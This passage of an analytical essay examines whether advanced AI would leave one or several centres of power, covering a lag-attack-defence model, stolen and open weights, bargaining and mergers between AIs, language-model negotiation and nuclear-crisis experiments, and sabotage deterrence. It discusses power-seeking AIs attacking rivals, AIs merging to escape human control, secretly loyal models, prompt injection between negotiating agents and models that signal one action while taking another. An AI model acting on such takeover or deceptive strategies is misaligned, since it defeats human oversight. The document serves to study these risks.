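The follower might be quicker than the leader because it can copy the leader's methods, or because the leader spends extra time on alignment. In one example, the lag is 15 days, the defence time is 3 days, the attack time is 10 days, and the follower's takeoff is 20% shorter than the leader's. If the leader takes 100 days and the follower 80, the defence is ready on day 98 and the attack comes on day 110, so there are several poles. If the leader takes 10 days and the follower 8, the attack comes on day 20, before the defence is ready on day 26, so there is a single pole. The lag and the defence and attack times are the same in both cases, but the faster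 takeoff gives the follower less time to catch up.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that takeoff times may differ and say the model can easily include this. They left it out to limit the number of quantities users have to guess. This is reasonable for a first model, but it means that takeoff speed is irrelevant in the model because of a simplification, and it probably matters for real AI.

The Lag-Attack-Defense model also differs from Bostrom's account in how it treats the shape of takeoff. Bostrom imagines a year-long takeoff, with nine months of slower progress followed by three months of very fast progress. A leader six months ahead would be a superintelligence three months before the follower reached the fast part. In the model, the resulting gap in capability makes no difference, because a finished defence works however much more capable the attacker is. That is hard to believe when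 the AI that built the defence is far weaker than the attacker.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest replacing the all-or-nothing rule with a probability. In one formula, the leader's chance of winning is *C*₁^*m*/(*C*₁^*m* + *C*₂^*m*), where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the computing power that the leader and follower use in the conflict, and *m* measures how strongly an advantage in computing power affects the outcome. With *m* = 1, a leader that uses 1.28 times as much computing power as the follower wins 56% of the time, and one that uses 12.2 times as much wins 92% of the time. They acknowledge that the shape of takeoff would matter again under such a rule.

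They also claim that if capability grows at least linearly, the leader's chance of winning will not fall. But if capability replaces computing power in this formula, linear growth can lower that chance. A leader with 20 units to a rival's 10 has a 67% chance of winning, but only a 52% chance after both gain 90 units.

The outcome can also depend on whether the lag stays fixed in days when AIs work faster or slower. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which an attack takes 100 days, defence takes 50 and the follower is 51 days behind. The leader just wins, because the follower needs 101 days to catch up and prepare its defence. If limited resources make both attack and defence take 50% longer but the lag stays at 51 days, the attack takes 150 days and the follower needs only 126, so the follower survives. This is why they suggest limiting the resources that AIs can use.

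Take the case with a lag of 15 days, a defence time of 3 days and an attack time of 30 days, and suppose that AIs become ten times faster. The attack now takes 3 days and the defence 0.3. If the follower is still 15 days behind, the leader wins easily. But if the lag also shrinks by a factor of ten, to 1.5 days, the follower is safe after 1.8 days, before the attack can finish, and there are still several poles. The model's prediction for very fast AIs therefore depends on whether leads shorten as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo identified this same issue as a flaw in his own argument.

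### AIs that obey, bargain or answer to governments

The model applies only to AIs that seek power. Kirk-Giannini later co-wrote a review of arguments about catastrophic risk. Its abstract on PhilArchive describes the argument that advanced AIs are likely to seek power dangerously as one that holds "under certain assumptions". If the first AI does what its owner wants, the owner decides whether it attacks. A company might fear prosecution and a government might fear nuclear retaliation, so either could have much more to lose from a failed attack than an AI that answered to nobody.

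Governments could also change the outcome. If one detected the leading AI and shut it down within a week, an attack that needed ten days would never happen, however far behind the follower was. A government might instead help the leader or seize it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave such interventions out. They also doubt that the model suits conflicts between AIs and people, because people have no takeoff and a war against them might look more like a conventional one. A "unipolar" outcome in the model therefore means only that one AGI survives. A nuclear-armed state that this AGI couldn't overrule would still be a second pole.

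Excluding deals from the model is also open to doubt. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this by arguing that AIs could bluff about their strength and that a leader would still gain by attacking after the follower had made concessions. But they allow that a leader with a lot to gain from trade might keep to a deal.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) starts instead from the fact that war destroys things both sides want. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of what they are fighting over, each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would do better with an equal split. On this view, wars happen when the two sides disagree about their chances or can't trust each other to keep a deal, and rapid growth in one side's power makes trust harder. The paper is about war between AIs and people, but if the same reasoning applies between AIs, a fast takeoff could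 make conflict more likely even with equal takeoff times.

The two approaches also lead to opposite advice about information. Keeping AIs ignorant of one another's abilities may deter attacks if they can't make deals. But if they can, it may cause a war that neither side wants, and Goldstein's later paper recommends measuring AI capabilities better.

### What could fix the numbers

The Lag-Attack-Defense model comes from a draft that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein posted for feedback during a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. The center's *Simon Goldstein* page lists no journal for the draft, though it lists one for another paper by the same two philosophers. Goldstein's later paper does not cite the draft. The draft's probabilities are illustrative, and it contains no measurements of lag, attack time or defence time.

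Researchers could measure some of these, at least roughly. To measure the lag, they would need the dates on which rival developers' internal systems passed the same tests. To compare attack with defence, they could give copies of one AI the same practice system in a closed laboratory, ask some to find its flaws and others to repair them, and compare how long each task takes. They could repeat this with larger budgets to see whether defence catches up as investment rises, and with more targets to see whether extra rivals slow an attack.

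Such tests would cover only small parts of what counts as an attack in the model, since nobody can safely measure how long it takes to defeat a rival permanently. Today's AIs may also be a poor guide to AIs after takeoff. Comparing how long attack and defence take would still be especially useful, because if defence took longer than attack at every budget, no follower could be close enough behind the leader to be safe, and more developers could help only by slowing the attack.

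## How one or a few developers can leave many centres of power

If one company builds powerful AI long before anyone else, others may still end up with AI of their own. Rivals can copy or steal the system, governments and customers will want a share of it, and the people who built it may quarrel over what to do next. Any of these could create several centres of power. But most ways of spreading AI increase the number of users without creating more centres of power.

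### From one system to many

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treat the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to one or more AI systems. They name each arrangement by the number of human stakeholders, followed by the number of systems. A laboratory with sole control of the only powerful AI system is an example of single/single delegation. If it had several different systems, the delegation would be single/multi. Three governments that jointly direct one system are multi/single, and three governments with a system each are multi/multi. An institution counts as one stakeholder if it is united enough for an AI to treat it as one person, but Critch and Krueger leave open how to tell whether it is.

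They describe four pathways out of single/single delegation, in which one stakeholder has one AI system. Outsiders will want to own the system or share control of it because it is so capable. Its creators may also disagree about how to use it, especially if they never settled the question because they doubted they would succeed. Either pathway leads to several stakeholders with one system. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and other research groups that see what the system can do have reasons to build their own. These two pathways lead to several stakeholders with several systems.

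Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis holds that soon after one stakeholder can delegate effectively to one powerful AI, others will probably have incentives to share control of it or replicate it. Those incentives may not be enough, because an owner whose AI has given it a decisive strategic advantage can refuse to share the AI and stop anyone from building another. The thesis is also about the number of stakeholders and systems, which can differ from the number of poles. For example, a company that sells copies of its AI to a thousand businesses has brought about multi/multi delegation, even if it can switch off every copy.

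Whether someone who obtains AI is independent of its developer depends on three conditions. They need enough computing power of their own to run the AI on the scale of a serious conflict. They need to be able to alter the model, or they will be stuck with the limits and loyalties the developer trained into it. And the developer must not be able to block their actions by switching off or restricting the AI.

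| Route | Own computing power? | Able to alter the model? | Free of the developer's veto? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent replication | Must acquire it | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen weights | Must already have it | Yes, given the skill | Yes |
| Published weights | Must acquire it | Yes, given the skill | Yes |
| Sale of access | No, uses the seller's | Only as the seller allows | No |
| Shared control | Only if some hardware is under its sole control | Only with the partners' consent, unless it has its own copy | Only if it can leave with a working copy |
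| Copies with different aims | Must gain control of it | Only if it controls its own training | Only if no one can shut it down |

An actor that passes all three tests is independent of the developer, but its own government may still be able to overrule it. A state is therefore much more likely than a company to become a centre of power by any of these routes.

### Building or stealing a second system

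A rival that builds its own AI can train it however it likes, but it still depends on hardware. If the rival's chips come from the leader's country, or it rents data centres there, the leader's government may be able to stop it.

Cost might also keep rivals out. In its analysis of a single Western AGI project, Forethought accepts that expensive training favours fewer projects, but doubts that it favours only one. Suppose training an AGI costs $100 billion and the market brings in $250 billion. Two projects that split the market evenly would each earn $125 billion and cover their costs, while three would each earn about $83 billion and lose money. This assumes competition doesn't drive prices down. A state might accept the loss, though, for the sake of its security.

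Stealing an AI's weights lets a thief skip the research. If the theft happens on the day the developer finishes training, the thief will be almost level with the developer, which no independent rival is likely to match. But the developer will go on improving its AI, and a thief without good researchers will fall behind again. The stolen AI may also be secretly loyal to the developer. A state with large data centres might become a centre of power by stealing the weights. A criminal gang could do a great deal of harm with them, but probably couldn't run enough copies of the AI to hold off a government.

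### Published weights and the lag

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that anyone can download such a model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor it. This is dangerous when the user is a criminal, but it also gives users independence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to help defend itself. Hugging Face needed no one's permission to use the model. It isn't a centre of power, because governments can overrule it, but a state could use open weights in the same way.

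However, the best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier, compared with three months in Epoch's study of 2023 to 2025. The average gap in capability was eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

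The true lag may be longer. Epoch's method treats an open model as having caught up when the scores are close, and without this allowance the lag would be six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares results on the two kinds of test and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private results might exaggerate the gap somewhat, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may not run them well. Closed developers also sometimes hold back their best models, which Epoch can't score.

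In computer security, AISI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model from February on 70 short tasks, but only matched one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks against whole networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a more recent figure of six to seven months for October 2026. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap had widened again.

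Whether a lead of a few months matters depends on what the leader can do in that time. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a follower four months behind the leader, with a defence that takes two weeks, would survive an attack that takes five months but not one that takes one month.

A rich follower might also be able to close the gap in ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each tripling of efficiency adds seven points to the index. If so, making up eight points would take about three and a half times as much computing power in training. A large state might be able to afford this if it could get the chips.

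However, today's lag may not predict the lag during takeoff. Two closed models made unusually large jumps in security tests in April 2026, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. CAISI, an American government body that tests AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for computer security at release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

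Open models also depend on developers' willingness to publish them. Epoch's records show that Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 but kept those of Muse Spark private in April 2026. A developer with a model that could decide a conflict would have far more reason to keep its weights private. Models already published would remain available, but their users would have to improve them without further help.

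### Selling access without giving up control

Many people can use an AI while very few have its full power, as OpenAI's plan for releasing Astra shows. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon release the model, but that only a group of testers would at first have its most advanced computer security abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" in this field, and that such models can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The testers included the American government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI would not name the companies.

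In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find such flaws. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that only vetted customers can use the model, that their requests must normally come from approved networks, and that OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what each customer is allowed to do. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in its wider access programme, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

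Buying access doesn't make any of these customers a centre of power, because OpenAI can close their accounts. The American government is a possible exception, because it may be able to overrule a decision to close its account.

Access to a powerful model can still give a customer benefits that last after the access ends. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop ways to exploit 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. These figures have had little independent checking. But if a customer uses such a model to find and repair flaws in its own systems, it keeps the repairs when its account closes. A state that bought access for a year might need less time to defend itself later, and could be more likely to survive as a centre of power. The seller would have to allow this use, and a hostile seller could have its AI overlook a few flaws.

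Those who can't get access have reason to turn to open models. ORF Middle East, a think tank, wrote in August 2026 that only a few hundred approved organisations could use the American models most capable in computer security. It thought most states might have no other realistic option in the near term than to build their defences on open models. Restricting access may therefore push states towards AI that is less capable but that no developer can take away.

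### Shared control and copies that drift apart

Two states that pay for a powerful AI together could become two poles if each has a complete copy, a data centre on its own territory and engineers who can retrain the model, because either could then leave the partnership with a working system. If each instead holds half of a digital key, neither can run the AI without the other, so neither has an AI of its own. Similarly, if a developer's founders quarrel, whoever keeps the weights and the data centre keeps the AI. Those who leave take only their knowledge, which might help them to build another.

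Critch and Krueger's pathways all begin with what people want, but a more speculative route begins with the AIs themselves. Copies of one model might develop different aims if they kept learning from different work, or if two armies retrained their copies for years. Hubinger thinks fine-tuning doesn't change an AI's ultimate aims, which counts against this route, though years of retraining might do more than ordinary fine-tuning. Even if the aims did change, a developer that still controlled the data centre could shut down an unruly copy and restore an earlier version. The copy would be a separate centre of power only if it had secured its hardware against people and the other copies.

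### One Western project

If the West merged its AGI projects, as in the plan that Forethought examines, it would have one developer. The number of centres of power that followed would depend on how that project ran and who managed to copy it.

The merger would pool the West's computing power, which could lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time to slow down once AI became dangerous. But a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, which could cancel the gain even if China did not speed up in response. Forethought also points out that competition has some safety benefits, because rivals examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Regulation might restrain the worst of the racing without a merger.

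The project would more clearly increase the risk of concentrated power. Fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, so insiders could more easily train the AI to be secretly loyal to them. With no Western rival, the project could also keep its best systems to itself. Forethought considers rules that would let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or that would bar the project from political lobbying. But a dominant project wouldn't need to sell its products to survive, as a company with competitors does. It would share its AI only because the rules required it to, and it might ignore them once it was powerful enough.

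A merged project could be harder to steal from because it would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money for security. But employees and buildings also create openings, so a project bigger than all the separate ones combined might have more weak points. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. If so, better security might do little to prevent a second centre of power, since most of the thieves it stopped would be too weak to become one.

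Forethought tentatively opposes a merger, partly because its researchers put the chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe below 10%. They acknowledge that the danger of an AI takeover might outweigh that of concentrated power. Someone who thought a catastrophe much more likely, and trusted a single project to be more careful, could reasonably favour the merger.

To keep the leading project from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, Forethought suggests outside oversight, cheap access to models nearly as good as the leader's best, and a requirement that the leader sell some model weights to other projects. Only the sale of weights would give other projects something the leader couldn't later withdraw. The requirement would cover models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of the leader's best, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra hardware. Cunningham and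 colleagues estimate that a tenfold difference in effective computing power corresponds to about 15 points on the Epoch index. That is nearly twice the gap between open and closed models in early 2026, so the requirement would have changed little then, but it would matter if the leader's advantage began to grow.

### Choosing many poles

Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that someone might create a multipolar world on purpose to keep superintelligence under control. The engineer Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services is a well-known proposal for AI without a single superintelligent agent. In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which funds research on new technologies, describes it as a world where AI consists of many specialised services, each delivering a particular result with a given amount of time and resources. Services can also do AI research,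 because creating a new service is itself a task. Together they could do everything a general AI could, although no single service could.

Such a world could still have one pole, because one company might own all the services and the hardware they run on. If different owners held services that everyone else needed, domination would be harder, much as in Takahashi's ecosystem scenario.

Duettmann argues that people have explored the possibility of a multipolar world too little, though she doesn't claim that such a world would certainly be better. She worries that a single organisation in charge of AGI would impose its values on everyone and attract ruthless people. It would also have fewer testers than a whole ecosystem, so it might miss signs that an AI was deceptive. At the multipolar extreme, she imagines a network of people and AIs that cooperate under shared rules. She calls a world with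 a few national AI projects intermediate, though it would have several centres of power if none of the governments could overrule the others.

Some of her proposals would help actors remain independent. She praises seL4, a small operating-system core that gives each part of a system only the access it needs, so that an attacker who breaks into one part can't easily take over the rest. Mathematical proofs support this isolation, and systems built on seL4 withstood attack in a test by DARPA, the American military research agency. If such software were widely used, followers could defend themselves sooner. She also favours open-source AI tools for particular sciences. Users could run and alter these tools without permission, but a tool that predicts the results of neuroscience experiments would not protect them from a hostile AGI.

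Another proposal would let several organisations train a neural network without handing over their data. Andrew Trask has shown how they could train an encrypted network in turn, each on its own data. Only the network's owner could decrypt it, so the owner would keep control of it and the organisations would remain dependent on the owner. Duettmann accepts that the method isn't yet practical for large AI systems.

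None of these proposals gives anyone more computing power. The Foresight Institute offers $3 million to $5 million a year in grants for such work. That could pay for useful software, but for very little of the hardware that a new centre of power would need. Duettmann leaves open whether more efficient models and chips will eventually let powerful AI run on small devices. If they do, many more actors could run it independently, though those with the largest data centres could still run far more copies.

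## Whether several centres of power would stay separate

Several centres of power may exist when takeoff ends and later become one. One centre could conquer the others, outgrow them, absorb them because larger organisations work better, or merge with them by agreement. States rarely merge as equals, but such mergers could matter much more between AIs, which might be able to make agreements that governments can't.

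### Conquest and growth

Even if the first powerful AI does not shut out its rivals, a single centre of power could still form later. Bostrom's chapter on multipolar scenarios suggests that one possible cause is a second technological transition. For example, the first digital minds might be copies of human brains that run on computers, and several countries might have them at about the same time. One country might then use its digital workers to design a far more capable AI and gain the decisive strategic advantage that nobody had gained before.

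If there are many such transitions, even a small risk in each adds up. Suppose each has a 20% chance of leaving only one pole, and a single pole never breaks up once it has formed. The chance that several poles remain after five transitions is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. But this assumes the risk stays the same. If it halved with each transition, because defences improved or large technological surprises became rarer, several poles would have about a 65% chance of lasting indefinitely.

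*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how AI could upset the balance between states, calls it implausible that several groups would hold a decisive strategic advantage at different times without using it to entrench themselves. If that is right, once one group gets such an advantage, probably no other group will get one later.

One pole could also come to dominate more gradually, by growing faster than the others. If two equal economies grow at 20% and 30% a year, the second is 2.2 times as large after ten years and 11 times as large after thirty. But a larger economy alone does not allow one pole to overrule another. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons help keep it independent. A smaller pole is in danger mainly if its rival's growth produces a way around its defences, or if the smaller pole expects this to happen and attacks first.

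### Economies of scale

Organisations stop growing partly because they become hard to manage. A company has to check that its employees do what it pays them for, and an army has to guard against desertion. Bostrom uses the word "superorganism" for a large group of digital minds that share a goal and will sacrifice themselves for it. Such a group would need much less supervision, so it could grow far larger than a human organisation and still act together. It could also hold conquered territory more easily, because it would not need to find people willing to police the area.

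This works only if the copies care about the group's goal more than about themselves. The same technology might also make it cheaper for separate groups to trade and enforce contracts, which would reduce what they gain by combining. And economies of scale can stop before one organisation covers the whole world. If organisations were most efficient at a third of the world economy, there would be room for three poles.

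### Merger by agreement

Bostrom also considers a union by treaty, which would bring the powers the benefits of a singleton, such as an end to arms races. A treaty would create a singleton in Bostrom's sense only if the union could prevent all threats to its supremacy, including internal ones. The members of the European Union have given much of their authority to common institutions, but they have not formed a singleton, because any of them can leave.

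Yudkowsky thinks AIs could go much further. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he claims that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, because the agents could examine and reason about one another's code. Each could then see whether the others would keep an agreement, whereas human negotiators have to rely on reputation or the threat of punishment. A merger is also one possible ending of the AI 2027 scenario. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* recounts that the leading American AI either takes over the world first or forms a coalition with its Chinese rival.

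An example shows why two AIs might want this. Suppose one wants to build as many telescopes as possible and the other wants to plant as many forests as possible. They are competing for resources worth 100. The telescope AI has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would destroy 30% of the resources. It can therefore expect 0.6 × 70 = 42 from fighting, and the forest AI can expect 0.4 × 70 = 28.

They could instead divide the resources 60 to 40 and stay separate, but each would then have to guard against the other. If guarding takes 10% of what each has, they are left with 54 and 36. In a merger, they would jointly build a successor, hand everything over to it, and shut themselves down. The successor would spend 60 on telescopes and 40 on forests.

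| | Telescopes | Forests |
|---|---|---|
| War, on average | 42 | 28 |
| Armed peace | 54 | 36 |
| Merger | 60 | 40 |

Both AIs do best by merging. Any successor that spent between 54 and 64 on telescopes would be better for both than armed peace, so they would not have to agree on exactly 60. The successor would be a single centre of power, because neither of the original AIs would be left to overrule it.

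The argument depends on each AI being able to check what the other has done. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. A program might cooperate only if the other program is identical to it. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by changing it, because any change ends the cooperation.

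But a modern AI consists of billions of numbers (its weights) that nobody can yet read in this way. Even if an AI could read its rival's weights, it would need to know that the rival actually used them and had no second data centre hidden. More capable AIs might be better both at checking such things and at hiding them.

The AIs must also roughly agree on each side's chance of winning a war. If the forest AI thought it had a 70% chance, it would expect 49 from war and would refuse a successor that gave it only 40.

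Finally, they must be able to divide what they are fighting over. If the forest AI wanted there to be no telescopes anywhere, no division would satisfy both. They could instead hold a lottery in which the telescope AI had a 60% chance of getting everything. Since a lottery destroys nothing, both would prefer it to a war with the same odds. But the loser would have to give up everything while it could still fight, so both would need to bind themselves to the result beforehand.

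Yudkowsky's claim applies most directly to AIs that decide for themselves what to do. If the poles are governments whose AIs obey them, the governments would have to agree to the merger, and they might refuse to give up their independence even if their AIs could design a perfect treaty.

### Why rational powers might still fight

The idea that both sides lose from war comes from political scientist James Fearon's bargaining model, which Goldstein uses. Let *p* be the first side's chance of winning and *d* the share of the resources that war would destroy. The first side will accept any share larger than *p*(1 − *d*), and the second will accept any deal that leaves the first with less than 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These limits differ by *d*, so the more destructive a war would be, the wider the range of peaceful deals that both sides prefer to it.

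Bargaining can fail if the two sides disagree about *p*. If both are too optimistic, there may be no deal that both prefer to war. This happens when their estimates of the first side's chance of winning differ by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy 20% of the resources, they can disagree by up to 25 percentage points and still make a deal. If it would destroy only 5%, a disagreement of six points is enough to cause a war. AIs might therefore be more likely to fight if they could do so without destroying much, perhaps by taking over one another's computers intact.

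Goldstein expects AIs and people to disagree about their chances of winning a war against each other. AI capabilities are hard to measure, no such war has ever happened, and the two sides might analyse the same information very differently. His paper is about war between AIs and people, but some of these reasons would also apply to war between AIs. They too would have untried weapons and no record of earlier wars. If developers had trained them in similar ways, however, they might analyse information more similarly than an AI and a person would. They would also be less likely to assume that AIs will always be docile, a mistake Goldstein thinks many people may make.

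AIs would still have reasons to keep secrets. Suppose one of them knows of an unrepaired flaw in its rival's computers. Revealing the flaw would prove its strength, but the rival would then repair it. Each side may therefore hold back the evidence that would convince the other to make a deal. Each might also bluff, which would give the other reason to doubt even honest claims.

War can also break out when both sides know the odds but can't trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein is especially worried about sudden shifts in power. Suppose two AIs are dividing resources worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. If they fight now, the winner takes both years' resources, less the 20% that war destroys. One AI has a 90% chance of winning now but will have only a 10% chance after its rival's next upgrade.

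Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 160 = 144 to the declining AI. To avoid war, its rival might offer it all 100 this year. But next year the rival could expect 72 from fighting, so it would give up no more than 28. Peace is therefore worth at most 128 to the declining AI, which is less than 144, so it attacks. If its chance of winning fell only to 70%, it could expect at least 56 next year. Peace could then be worth 156 or more, so the two could make a deal.

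Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational powers can often handle gradual shifts in power by bargaining, while sudden shifts are more dangerous. Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor is one of his examples of a state acting to prevent a shift. AI capabilities might change much faster, because a new model can have abilities its predecessor lacked and AIs might improve themselves.

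Some deals would change the balance of power. If two AIs are arguing over a chip factory, the one that gets it will be in a better position to demand more later. Goldstein makes a similar point about an AI's freedom to improve itself and about off-switches, since the side that concedes on either becomes weaker in any later dispute.

A merger could solve this problem, because the successor would keep to the agreed terms however the balance of power would otherwise have changed. A sharp shift in power therefore makes a merger more attractive if AIs can verify it, but raises the risk of war if they can't. The disagreement about whether AIs would unite is therefore largely about whether they could check one another's commitments.

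Even powers at war can benefit from limits on the fighting. In one of Goldstein's examples, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side does better by holding back only if it thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to do the same. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people limit wars by finding obvious places to stop, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and other weapons. Goldstein fears that AIs and people would lack such shared stopping places, because an AI may have no cities or civilians. Two AIs might find some of their own, particularly if they had learned from the same human writing.

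### Incompatible bargaining strategies

AIs could also fail to agree because their developers built them to bargain in different ways. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, a 2020 post on the AI Alignment Forum, the researcher Jesse Clifton points out that a bargaining situation usually has many equilibria. Two AIs may each act according to a different one.

Suppose two AIs are dividing resources worth 100, and the first controls 70% of the world's computing power. Its developer has trained it to insist on a share in proportion to what each side contributes, so it demands 70. The second AI's developer has trained it to insist on equal shares, so it demands 50. The demands add up to 120. Each would be sensible if the other AI followed the same rule, but if neither AI gives way, they fight.

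An AI could avoid this by giving way whenever a rival is stubborn, but that would encourage rivals to be stubborn. Clifton describes a similar problem with beliefs. Two AIs might see the same evidence about hidden weapons and reach different conclusions because they started from different assumptions.

Better reasoning after deployment might not solve either problem, because both AIs could be reasoning correctly from what their developers gave them. The developers could instead agree on a bargaining rule beforehand. But they would then have to bargain over the rule, since proportional shares favour the stronger party and equal shares favour the weaker one.

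### Experiments with language models

Current language models reach many agreements. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times. Warm agents tended to do better, although dominant ones were especially good at claiming a large share for themselves. Some entrants used prompt injection, putting instructions into a message in the hope that the other AI would follow them. An AI that is vulnerable to this can't safely bargain over anything important.

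Models have done less well at sharing a resource. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues had five agents fish from the same lake, where the remaining fish doubled every month up to the lake's limit. The agents could therefore take half the fish from a full lake every month without running out. The researchers tried 15 models in this game and two similar games, and even the best model kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of its runs.

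Those models are old now, but in a later experiment better reasoning did not reliably help models cooperate. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had models play a repeated game in which everyone benefits from a common fund but each player does better by letting others pay. OpenAI's o1 models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer, struggled to cooperate, while some models without this training kept contributing.

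The most worrying results come from simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models could signal one action and take another, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance, and no model chose to give way or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

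These models were playing a part with nothing real at stake, and they may have been imitating the many stories in which a crisis gets out of hand. The sample of 21 games is also small. No AI in these experiments could verify another's code and bind itself to a promise, so the experiments do not test the abilities Yudkowsky's argument relies on. They do give us reason to doubt that AIs will cooperate automatically as they become more capable. A more informative experiment would put the same models through the same crisis with and without a reliable way to make binding promises, and compare the number of wars.

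### Deterrence by sabotage

Before superintelligence exists, states might try to stop a rival from becoming the only centre of power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state seemed close to sole control of a superintelligence, others would sabotage its project, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage states from seeking sole control. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because the victim could destroy them in return.

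*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal against its critics. It argues that no state could trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully, and that even an ally would be in danger if the developer lost control of the superintelligence. Sabotage also looks feasible, because data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links.

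Their main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research without people. Rivals would respond to worrying activity with milder measures first, and with more severe sabotage if those failed. This policy would operate before powerful AI arrives, but if it worked, several centres of power would be more likely afterwards, because nobody could get far enough ahead to overrule the rest.

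Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection by the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues that a state loses much the same thing by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. If so, the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state, and a sabotaged project leaves it 10 worse off than never starting. Trying is then worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is above about 91%.

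Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the policy can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would go more slowly. That is reasonable, but it means the sabotage has to work repeatedly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether it could.

According to the same paper, the threat could work only within a narrow range of security. Projects would need enough security to keep their AI from spreading to criminals and other non-state groups. But other states would still need to be able to watch and sabotage them, because a project that nobody could penetrate would be free to race ahead.

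David Abecassis, another critic whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. They reply that most projections put it at months to years. But if it took years, followers would also have a better chance of catching up without sabotage, so the threat of sabotage is most needed in very fast takeoffs, where it is least reliable.

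The policy could also cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. Rehman and his colleagues worry that a state might attack too early, acting on poor intelligence about its rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja say any race to superintelligence has this danger, and clear warnings and inspections would reduce it. They may be right about a race without agreed rules, but a government that had already prepared and justified sabotage might be quicker to carry it out on weak evidence.

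*Against racing to AGI* adds that the policy could work only if the important decision-makers believed in it, and that improvements in hardware and algorithms would probably make it temporary. It also warns that states under such a regime would want AIs that strongly favour their own side and police its rivals, which might make those AIs more inclined to seek power. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that deterrence is temporary, but hope it will hold for some years and push states towards verifiable agreements.

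### Agreement between the United States and China

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government's account, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it an AI dialogue. Both governments scheduled the next exchange for November at the latest.

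Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

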